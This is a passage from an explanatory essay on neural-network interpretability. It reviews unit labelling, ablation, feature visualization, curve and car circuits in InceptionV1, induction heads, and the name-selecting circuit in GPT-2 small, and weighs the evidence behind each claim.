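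Some of these losses must be due to chance, because picking the worst of 365 results for every unit will turn up some bad ones. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random and removed the new axes one at a time. The worst losses were smaller than for the original units, which supports the 2017 rotation result without relying on Broden or any other list of concepts. They also found that selectivity, which hardly predicts a unit's effect on overall accuracy, predicts its effect on the class it matters to most.

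The two studies are therefore compatible, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Morcos and colleagues were right about overall accuracy, but a researcher who ignored the "bed" unit would misunderstand how the network recognizes bedrooms.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing units from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks do not need class selectivity, that it sometimes makes them worse, and that studying it in single neurons may be "a red herring". This is strong evidence that good performance doesn't require selective units, but weaker evidence against studying them, because someone reverse engineering a particular network needs to know what that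 network uses, even if a different one could do without it.

### Twenty units for a ski resort

Bau, Zhu and colleagues combined the concept labels with ablation in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). They studied VGG-16, a deeper network than AlexNet, which had been trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. This time a separate image-labelling network marked the concepts, and each unit's threshold was set at the top 1% of its activations. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, often with several units for one concept. One unit picked out airplanes, even though the training labels named only scenes.

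To find out what such units do, Bau and colleagues removed each one and measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. For ski resorts, the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows the results of removing the 20 most important units, or all the other units.

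| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other scenes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a scene reduced the network's accuracy on it to 53.0% on average, close to guessing, while removing the other 492 lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

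If each of 365 scenes depends on 20 of the 512 units, an average unit serves about 14 scenes. The code for scenes is thus distributed over many units, much as Hinton and colleagues had proposed, but many of those units also represent a concept that people can name. The units that matched a concept best also tended to matter to many scenes, which may be why an index of preference for a single class understated their importance.

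Bau and colleagues also used the units to study an adversarial attack, the kind of tiny change to a picture that Szegedy and colleagues had discovered. An attack that made the network mistake a ski resort for a bedroom reduced the activity of the snow, mountain, house and tree units. It also activated units for beds, heads and sofas where the picture had none. The labels help to explain the error, but they evidently hold only for ordinary photographs, because the attack can activate a "bed" unit when the picture contains no bed.

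The image generators also provide causal evidence. When Bau and colleagues switched off the 20 "tree" units in the church generator, the walls and windows that the trees would have hidden appeared in their place. The buildings otherwise stayed intact, so the effect was fairly specific to trees, but nearly half of the tree pixels remained. In a generator of kitchens, the activity of one "window" unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture had a large window, and the network sometimes produced large windows without activating that unit. So even a correctly labeled unit may be only one of several parts that produce the object.

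### Units that match no concept

These experiments showed that units in several image classifiers match human concepts better than random axes do, and that some classes depend heavily on particular units. The experiments did not establish how many units match no concept. In 2017, human raters did not confirm a description for 62 of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, or for 130 of the 256 in its second convolutional layer.

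Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, suspected that single labels were too crude. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained on scenes, the best single concept for each unit had an average IoU of only 0.059. They therefore searched for combinations of up to ten concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. One unit labelled "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields, and its IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17. The average rose to 0.099, which still leaves most of the units' behaviour unexplained.

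Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% were polysemantic. Such judgments depend on the inspector's imagination. For example, they recognized a detector of vertical rails, a concept missing from the Broden dataset, in the seemingly arbitrary formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape".

The count also depends on how much of a unit's activity is included. Mu and Andreas, like the first version of Network Dissection, looked only at the top 0.5%. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) covers a wider range of activation. In its sample of 128 units, about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in that range, and about 15% responded to related concepts throughout. I would not conclude that 85% of units are arbitrary mixtures, because the weakest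 responses covered almost the whole dataset and may not represent anything specific.

Zhou and colleagues had seen the same effect in 2017. One unit responded most strongly to paintings and another to horses, but with a looser threshold the best label for both was "brown".

Even units with clear labels are less reliable than the word "detector" implies. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) tests such units with standard signal detection measures and finds that they miss many of their objects, respond to many other things, or both. The airplane unit in VGG-16 shows how this fits with the results of Bau and colleagues. With a suitable threshold, it separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy, weighting both groups equally. But only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the unit errs equally often on both groups, about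 84 of every 85 images that activate it contain no airplane. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more airplanes.

A low score has several possible causes. Mu and Andreas list noisy activations, mistakes by the unit, and concepts that Broden lacks. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of a missing concept. A unit that responded perfectly to such corners could score as badly as one that mixed unrelated things, so we can't infer from the number of unmatched units how many are mixtures.

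## Circuits in image networks

Network Dissection can only recognize a concept that somebody has already labelled. Between 2017 and 2021, a group around Chris Olah, first at Google and then at OpenAI, tried to understand units without a fixed list of concepts. They studied one image classifier in great detail, looking first at its neurons and then at the weights between them. The network was InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, and the results appeared in Distill, an online journal that experimented with new forms of scientific publishing. Distill's introduction to the series on circuits puts the size of InceptionV1 at around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to attempt them all. (A neuron here is usually a whole filter, as in Network Dissection.)

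### Drawing what excites a neuron

The photographs that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead, because things occur together in photographs. If they all show dogs on grass, the neuron could be responding to the dogs or to the grass. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) therefore argued in *Feature Visualization* for constructing an image that activates the neuron, which separates the causes of its activity from things that merely accompany them.

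Let a(x) be the neuron's activation for the image x. The procedure starts from random noise and repeats one step many times:

new x = x + η × ∇a(x)

Here ∇a(x) gives, for every pixel, how much the activation would change if that pixel changed slightly, and η sets the step size. Each step therefore changes the image in the direction that raises the activation fastest.

By itself, this produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the neuron strongly and seem closely related to the adversarial changes that Szegedy and colleagues had found. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert reduced these patterns in two ways. Before each step, they shifted, rotated and rescaled the image by small random amounts (up to 5 degrees of rotation, for example), so that only patterns that survive such changes could build up. They also took the steps in a different coordinate system, based on spatial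 frequencies and decorrelated colours, which stops fine detail from dominating. After 2,560 steps, the images were often easy to recognize.

Every remedy of this kind involves a trade-off. If the constraints are weak, the image may bear little resemblance to the photographs the network will process. Strong constraints produce realistic images, but some of what they show may come from the constraints rather than the neuron.

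A single image may also show only part of what a neuron responds to. Nguyen and colleagues had dealt with this by starting from clusters of photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert instead constructed several images at once and penalized them for resembling one another. One neuron's single image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The more varied images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that most strongly activated the neuron broadly confirmed this, and they included one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. But the penalty can add details unrelated to the neuron, such as stray eyes, so it is still worth checking the images against photographs.

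Researchers have since built circuits that deliberately fool feature visualization, so a clean image does not prove what a neuron does. Its inventors had already cautioned that, by itself, the method "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

### Three claims

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, the essay that opened the series on circuits, set out three claims:

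- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. The essay's name for this is universality.

They called these claims speculative and modeled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. They also meant their own claims partly as advice on how to study networks.

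"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" defines a feature as any function that gives one number for each input. In practice, a feature is a direction in a layer, often just one neuron. A feature is meaningful if it genuinely responds to a property that someone can put into words, even if noisily. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them in the original network.

Olah and colleagues described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1 and two other well-known image networks. In all four, they had also seen high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine patterns on one side and coarse patterns on the other, and seem to help find the edges of objects against a blurred background. A proper test would have to show that these features were the same across networks, not merely correlated, and that the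 same weights connected them. If universality is false, circuits can still exist, but researchers would have to start again with each network and could not build up something like a periodic table of visual features.

### A car detector and its weights

A neuron in a convolutional network takes input from several neighbouring positions in the previous layer. The connection between two neurons is therefore a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Activity at a position excites the later neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

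One neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars. Weights connect it to detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels in the previous layer. According to Olah and colleagues, the neuron responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

A simplified example with made-up weights shows how a grid can encode this arrangement. Suppose the field of view has only a top half and a bottom half. The window detector has a weight of +1 in the top half and −1 in the bottom half, and the wheel detector has the reverse. Each detector outputs 1 where its object is present and 0 elsewhere.

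- An upright car has windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, which gives 1 + 1 = 2.
- An upside-down car gives −1 − 1 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0.
- A jumble with windows and wheels in both halves gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0.

So this neuron detects more than the presence of car parts. Anyone who knows what the earlier neurons detect can work this out from the weights without running the network on any photographs.

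The explanation of the car neuron depends on the labels of the earlier neurons, and it would fail if the "window" neuron responded to something else. But the labels also support one another, because it would be a strange coincidence if they were wrong and the weights still put the wheels underneath the windows.

A larger circuit detects dog heads and spans four layers. Over three of them, the network has separate neurons for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have relied on neurons that respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The group also found some causal evidence by removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks, after which the network misclassified animals that faced right.

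### Ten curve detectors

The group's most thorough study examined ten neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Curves are a useful test because they fall between edges, which nearly everyone agrees networks detect, and things like ears and faces, which many researchers doubted they detect. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves.

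The first test was feature visualization, which constructs images that strongly excite a neuron. These images always showed curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety. This counts against the possibility that one of the neurons detects clocks, which appeared in many of the photographs that most excited it. It also makes it unlikely that the neuron responds about equally strongly to something unrelated to curves.

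The neuron's weaker responses could still be to something other than curves, so a member of the group labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated it. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation and images with no curve. The strongest activations came reliably from curves, and weaker ones more often came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. But strong activations are very rare. The neuron is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and he had noticed no curve in many of the weak cases.

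How much this matters depends on whether images count equally or are weighted by how strongly they activate the neuron. If a neuron has the value 1 for nine images and 9 for a tenth, the tenth accounts for half of its total activation. Weighted this way, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activation. The group thought that labelling mistakes and noise explained much of the rest, because visualizing what had caused the weak activations often revealed subtle curves. This explanation is plausible, but the visualizations don't settle the matter. The group drew them from neurons in the previous layer, which include simpler curve detectors, so a curve could appear whenever those detectors were active, even by mistake.

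Artificial images avoid the labelling problem, because whoever draws them knows what they contain. Simple drawings of curves raised the neurons' activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above average. Straight lines and sharp corners had much less effect, and gradually rounding a corner increased the response. Changes in colour and brightness made little difference. These results show that the neurons don't respond to just any shape with the right orientation, or to a particular surface. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since tiny changes in orientation or curvature sometimes changed the activation greatly.

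Researchers tested the ten neurons together by rotating a photograph. As a curve turned away from one neuron's preferred orientation, that neuron's activation fell and the next one's rose, as expected if the neurons detect rotated versions of the same curve.

The remaining arguments came from the weights. The grid of weights between a simple curve detector and a later one with the same orientation has positive values laid out in the shape of the larger curve. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along the larger curve's path. Pieces with the opposite orientation inhibit it. In the next layer, the curve detectors feed into detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, as one would expect. Olah and colleagues admitted that they didn't understand many of the smaller weights. They also simplified the grids they showed by leaving out the ReLU between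 the two steps InceptionV1 uses to make these connections.

Finally, the group wrote the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared its neurons with those learned in training and found that they responded similarly across a range of radii and orientations. The handwritten network had about 50,000 parameters and handled varied colours and textures less well. The similar responses are strong evidence that the group's description of the algorithm was more than an after-the-fact rationalisation, because a vague or mistaken description would probably not have produced working curve detectors. They don't show that the group had understood everything the original neurons do.

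Olah and colleagues didn't claim to have ruled out every rare second use of the curve neurons, but their standard of evidence was far higher than for the units in the previous sections. The work took months, although they had expected to need only a week for ten neurons. They argued that nobody would need to repeat this effort for every neuron, because a visualization and some photographs usually reveal the main function quickly. That may be true, but the argument assumes that this quicker method is accurate for neurons nobody has studied as closely.

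Although its neurons are unusually clear, the family also leaves out some of the layer's curve features. *Zoom In* describes its members as covering all 360 degrees, but the detailed study found gaps between their preferred orientations, partly filled by neurons that each respond to two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports additional curve detectors along directions that combine neurons. They were found with sparse autoencoders, a later method that learns a list of directions from a layer's activations.

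### Texture, cherry-picking and microscopes

Several researchers had argued that image networks mainly recognize textures and local patterns. If so, a supposed dog-head detector might only be a fur detector. Olah and colleagues thought the disagreement was hard to define, partly because people lacked clear language to distinguish an object detector from "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

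Circuits make the difference between detecting texture and detecting shape concrete. A fur detector doesn't need separate left-facing and right-facing versions, and a detector of shiny metal doesn't need wheels below windows. These examples are good evidence that some neurons in InceptionV1 depend on shape and arrangement. They don't show how much the network's final answers depend on those neurons, so it could still rely mostly on texture, as the sceptics thought. Olah and colleagues also cited Morcos and colleagues among the sceptics, for suggesting that meaningful neurons matter less than uninterpretable ones. They responded with examples and their experience of "thousands of hours" of studying neurons, but didn't measure how much the meaningful neurons matter.

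A reader might also suspect the group of showing only the circuits that made sense. They had chosen their examples to be illustrative, and one later critic complained that they had not corrected for the number of hypotheses they tried. Their main answer was to publish much more than the examples. They sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families and let readers click on any neuron to see its weights to the 50 most strongly connected neurons in the layers before and after, so anyone could look for counterexamples. But the group called the families "ad-hoc" and had given many neurons only a few minutes of attention. Publishing the weights makes selection easier to detect, but a plausible explanation of a circuit can still be wrong.

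Olah and colleagues responded to the worry that circuits research is too qualitative to be scientific by pointing out that the discovery of cells was qualitative too. Their better answer was that claims about circuits, even small ones, are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. By that standard, the evidence for the dog-head circuit was thin, since their essay left testing it by editing its weights to a future article.

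### Cats, foxes and cars

Some neurons did not look like curve detectors. *Feature Visualization* shows images constructed to activate neuron 55 in layer mixed4e, a fairly late layer, and they contain cats, foxes and cars. The paper concludes that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks. Three years later, Olah and colleagues described the same neuron as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

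Olah and colleagues called neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. A broad but natural concept might explain the turtle and scuba diver unit of Nguyen and colleagues, but Olah and colleagues rejected such an explanation for their cat and car neuron. Its visualizations showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, not some subtle property that cats and cars share. This is better evidence of polysemanticity than the turtle and scuba diver unit, but it relies heavily on visualization, and optimizing the images for variety is known to add things that don't belong.

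One neuron can't show how common the problem is. Olah and colleagues wrote that networks "often" contain polysemantic neurons, and also that the typical neuron (or in some cases another direction) is understandable. They gave no count for either statement. (The essay's second author is the same Cammarata who disputed much of this evidence in 2026.)

Even a moderate number of polysemantic neurons would be a serious obstacle to studying circuits. A weight between two neurons with one meaning each describes how one feature affects another. If each neuron has five meanings, that weight stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider them separately. A path through four such neurons has 5⁴ = 625 possible readings. The car neuron's weights were easy to read only because the neurons at both ends seemed to have a single meaning.

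The car circuit in InceptionV1 gave Olah and colleagues a clue to the cause of polysemantic neurons. One layer has a pure car detector, but the next layer instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them again, so an inability to tell them apart does not explain the mixed neurons. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network use fewer neurons for cars and save the others for more important tasks.

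A made-up example shows how this could work. Three neurons detect poodles, terriers and beagles. Each dog gives its own neuron the value 1 and the other two 0, while a car gives all three 0.6. In the next layer, one neuron adds the three values, subtracts 1.2 and applies a ReLU, which gives 0 for any single dog and 0.6 for a car. Another neuron takes the poodle value, subtracts the other two and applies a ReLU, which gives 1 for a poodle and 0 for a car. The network can therefore tell cars from dogs without a car neuron in the earlier layer. If a poodle stands in front of a car, however, the three values are 1.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and the later poodle neuron gives only 0.4. This is why Olah and colleagues added the condition that cars and dogs rarely appear together.

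The spread of the car feature was observed in one circuit, and the saving of neurons is a hypothesis about why it happens. Testing this would require changing the number of features or neurons and checking whether the mixing also changes, which is easier in much smaller networks.

### What it means to call features directions

The claim that features correspond to directions is partly consistent with the 2013 warning by Szegedy and colleagues that single units are not special. *Feature Visualization* takes a position between theirs and that of Bau and colleagues, reporting that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. Olah and colleagues often found single neurons the most helpful to study, but allowed that other directions might be better, especially where neurons are polysemantic.

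They did not accept that meaning belongs only to the space as a whole. If a layer has a limited set of meaningful directions, it still has parts whose connections researchers can study. Their glossary defines the weight from direction n₁ to direction n₂ as n₁Wn₂ᵀ, where W is the matrix of weights between the two layers.

For example, suppose a layer has units A and B, with "cat" along (0.71, 0.71) and "car" along (0.71, −0.71), as in the first section. A neuron C in the next layer has weight 3 from A and −1 from B. It is hard to tell from these two weights how C responds to cats or cars, because each affects both A and B. But the weight from "cat" to C is 0.71 × 3 − 0.71 × 1 = 1.42, and the weight from "car" to C is 0.71 × 3 + 0.71 × 1 = 2.84, so cars excite C twice as strongly as cats do. Someone who knows the right directions can therefore read a circuit as easily as if each feature had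 its own neuron.

The same formula gives a number for every pair of directions, even when they are the wrong directions. The claim that features are directions therefore rules out very little until someone can say which directions are the features. In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert admitted that they had "almost no clue" how to select meaningful directions, or whether particularly meaningful ones exist. By 2020 Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers might "unfold" a trained network into one with only pure features, or train networks that never develop polysemantic neurons.

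## Circuits in transformers

The method that worked for the car circuit in InceptionV1 depends on neurons that each have a single meaning. Olah and a new group at the AI company Anthropic had much less success with the neurons in MLP layers when they tried to reverse engineer language models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) therefore began with small transformers that have attention layers but no MLP layers.

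Removing the MLP layers is a drastic simplification, since they contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. But it also removes every neuron that could respond to several unrelated features. The axes that still matter are the tokens of the vocabulary and the positions that a head can attend to. Both have obvious meanings, so Elhage and colleagues could describe the weights by their effects on tokens and positions without first working out what any hidden unit represents.

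### Where a head attends and what it copies

Let x_j be the residual stream at position j. An attention head adds this vector to the stream at position i:

Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j

Here A_ij is the share of attention that the head gives to position j when it processes position i. The head scores each position j with x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The QK matrix therefore affects only which positions the head attends to, while the OV matrix affects only what it copies from them. If researchers record the attention shares and hold them fixed, the output of an attention-only model becomes a linear function of its tokens, apart from rescaling by normalization.

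In a one-layer model, this makes it possible to analyze attention without interpreting the residual stream. The matrix W_E turns tokens into vectors, and W_U turns the final vectors into scores. For every pair of tokens, the table W_U W_OV W_E shows how much attending to the first token raises the score of the second. A similar table, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, shows how strongly one token attends to another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but every entry can be interpreted directly.

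The tables even explain some of the model's mistakes. A head predicts "keep … in mind" by attending from "in" back to "keep", which raises the score of "mind". If the same head also predicts "keep … at bay", attending to "keep" raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay", whichever preposition came last. The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models.

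"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares understanding a one-layer attention-only transformer to knowing how to query a large database. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but there are too many entries for anyone to keep in mind.

The same multiplication works between layers. If one block writes to the stream through the matrix W_out and a later block reads it through W_in, the product W_in W_out describes the connection between them, however many layers lie in between. Researchers therefore don't have to interpret the stream itself, which carries the combined output of every earlier block.

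### An induction head, token by token

In a two-layer transformer, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied most closely, heads combined in this way mainly to form a circuit that continues repeated sequences. If the text contains A B … A, the circuit raises the score of B as the next token.

Take the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", and suppose that the model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "Durs" and "ley". The circuit needs two heads. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The second-layer head is the induction head. At the last "Durs", it compares the current token with what the first head has written at each position:

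| Position | Token | Previous token, written by the first head | Does it match "Durs"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vernon | none | no |
| 2 | Durs | Vernon | no |
| 3 | ley | Durs | yes |
| 4 | and | ley | no |
| 5 | Petunia | and | no |
| 6 | Durs | Petunia | no |

If a match scores 6 and everything else scores 0, the softmax gives position 3 about 99% of the attention. The induction head's OV matrix then copies the token at that position, which raises the score of "ley".

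A one-layer model can't do this. Without the first head, the vector at position 3 contains "ley" but no record that "Durs" came before it, so the last "Durs" has nothing to match.

The rule works for any A and B, so Elhage and colleagues could test it on random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary knowledge of language does not help with such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the right places. The weights were also consistent with the rule, since the QK matrices of these heads, combined with the previous-token head, favoured matching tokens and their OV matrices favoured copying.

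The group later corrected part of this account. A bug in their software had hidden some of the connections between heads, and two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Their description of the basic mechanism was still correct, but the model was more complex than they had thought.

### From small models to large ones

Language models usually predict a token better when they have more text before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured this in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. They proposed that induction heads are responsible for most of it, in transformers of any size. To find induction heads in large models, they defined them by their behaviour on a repeated random sequence. The head must attend to the token that followed the current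 token's previous occurrence and raise that token's score.

The group studied 34 transformers at many points in training. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly early on, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. At 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period, and one-layer models showed neither change. As one would expect from induction heads, the models got better at finishing "Dursley" in the opening of *Harry Potter* and worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

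This is a correlation. Olsson and colleagues noted that the models might be learning at that moment to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. They also had only about 15 snapshots for the large models, so a coincidence in timing is less surprising.

In small models they could intervene. They changed the architecture so that each head can blend the key at a position, which is the vector that other positions match against, with the key of the position before:

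new k_j = s × k_j + (1 − s) × k_{j−1}

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1. When s is near 0, the key at "ley" is nearly the key of "Durs", and a single layer is enough for an induction head. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models with it acquired in-context learning earlier than ordinary two-layer models did. Ordinary one-layer models therefore seem to have lacked a way to match against the previous token.

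Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time. In small attention-only models, this gave strong causal evidence that induction heads were responsible for almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, removing these heads also reduced in-context learning, but the group considered this only suggestive evidence that the heads accounted for most of it, because interactions between attention and MLPs could contribute too. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, only the timing and a handful of examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one induction head also attended to the matching words in translations between English, French and German. Another gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same category in an artificial sorting task.

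The evidence that induction heads exist is much stronger than the evidence for how much they contribute to in-context learning in large models. Later work makes it seem less likely that a single mechanism explains in-context learning. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces a circuit in which the first attention layer pools information from the context and the first MLP reads out the answer, without needing a second layer. Copying may also not be unique to induction heads. As *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) recounts, Bansal and colleagues pruned a model's heads, starting with those that copied least. Total copying ability fell almost linearly from the first head removed, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute to it.

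### Special axes that should not exist

The rotation argument, which failed for ReLU neurons, holds almost exactly for the residual stream because blocks read and write it only through matrices. Transformers are unusual in this respect, since image networks with a similar running sum usually apply a nonlinearity to it.

If no axis of the residual stream is special, a feature should lie along an arbitrary direction and spread over all the coordinates. In a stream with 1,280 dimensions, each coordinate would typically get about 1/√1280, or 3%, of the feature's length. But Tim Dettmers found that some coordinates in large transformers have values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports similar outliers in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates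 that sometimes reached extreme values.

They measured the effect with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. If features lie in random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A single outlier can raise this a lot. If 1,279 coordinates come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and one more coordinate is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3 in most layers, and randomly rotating its activations lowered it to almost exactly 3, so the model's coordinate axes did differ from arbitrary directions.

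Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then looked for the cause:

- They replaced the normalization step with one that treats all axes alike. The outliers remained.
- They rotated the stream of this trained model and adjusted its matrices to match. The loss barely changed, so the finished model doesn't depend on its axes, even with the rounding errors of real hardware.
- They trained new models with random rotations built in between the stream and the layers. These models performed just as well as the original, but the kurtosis of the stream was close to 3.

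That left Adam, the training algorithm, as the main suspected cause. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, so it distinguishes the axes along which the weights are stored from other directions. They called this conclusion provisional. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports it. A model with 12 million parameters developed the outliers when trained with Adam but not with plain gradient descent.

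However, the outliers are not good evidence that single coordinates of the stream are meaningful. A model can perform equally well without outliers, and none of these experiments tested whether the favoured axes represent anything. The experiments do show that the axes a trained network uses depend on the training algorithm as well as the architecture.

### How GPT-2 picks a name

Induction heads perform a very simple task. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues, most of them at the research group Redwood Research, wanted to explain how an unsimplified model handles something closer to ordinary language. They chose GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, and gave it sentences that stop just before a name, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small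 gives the correct name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference in score is 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

To find the heads responsible, the researchers needed an intervention that removes the relevant information and little else. They used activation patching, which involves running the model on two inputs, copying a component's activation from the second run into the first, and observing how the output changes. The second input was the same sentence with three unrelated names, so it had the same grammar but no correct answer.

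Patching a head in this way mixes its direct effect with its effects through later heads. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which tests one connection at a time:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save the activations.
2. Run it again on the original sentence. Give the head under test its value from the other sentence, and hold all other heads at their original values.
3. Save the input that now arrives at a chosen receiver, such as a later head or the final scores.
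4. Run the original sentence once more with only the receiver's input changed, and let everything after it respond normally.

If the gap between "Mary" and "John" shrinks, that connection was helping. The researchers started at the final scores, found the heads that affected them directly, then found the heads that affected those, and so on back to the beginning. They arrived at 26 heads in seven classes:

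| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first one and pass on its position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry these signals to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
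| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over from the name movers when somebody removes them |

Wang and colleagues also checked what the heads communicate. The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. By patching in activations from sentences with swapped positions or names, the researchers could reverse each signal separately. The gap between the two names was close to

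2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

where a signal counts as 1 when it is correct and −1 when reversed. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30, and the measured gap was −3.16. The model then preferred "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". This is much more specific than showing that some heads matter, because it predicts what happens when one changes their message.

Surprisingly, the circuit uses induction heads to pass on a position rather than to predict the next token. A head that researchers labelled from its behaviour on random tokens may therefore serve a different function on other inputs, much as a unit's top images can give an incomplete idea of what it responds to.

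### Three tests for a circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the whole explanation against three standards. They replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names. They left the MLPs running, so the tests concern only the attention heads.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the full model. The circuit's gap between the names was 0.46 smaller than the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. But the averages preserved the grammar of each sentence, so the circuit explains how the model selects between two names, but not how it predicts that a name should come next.

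If a model had two separate circuits for a task and either one was enough, a researcher who found only one would get a perfect faithfulness score despite missing the other. Wang and colleagues had already seen something similar. When they removed all three name movers, the gap fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

Their second standard, completeness, addresses this. If C is the circuit, M the model, F the average gap between the names, and K any set of heads in the circuit, then

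|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the example of the duplicate, removing the circuit that the researcher knows about leaves C with nothing while M still works, so the difference is large. The real circuit did well when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when the researchers searched for the worst sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original gap. Some important part of the mechanism was evidently still missing.

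The last standard, minimality, requires every head to contribute. Each of the 26 heads changed the gap by at least 1% of its original value after the researchers removed a suitable set of other heads, though some contributions were small.

If the model finds the right name by detecting which one has occurred twice, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence with a second "Mary", such as one about her having a good day. The model then preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% normally. Adding a sentence that repeated "John" instead did no harm. The researchers admitted that somebody could have thought of this trick without knowing about the circuit, and that they didn't fully understand why it worked.

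### Automating the search

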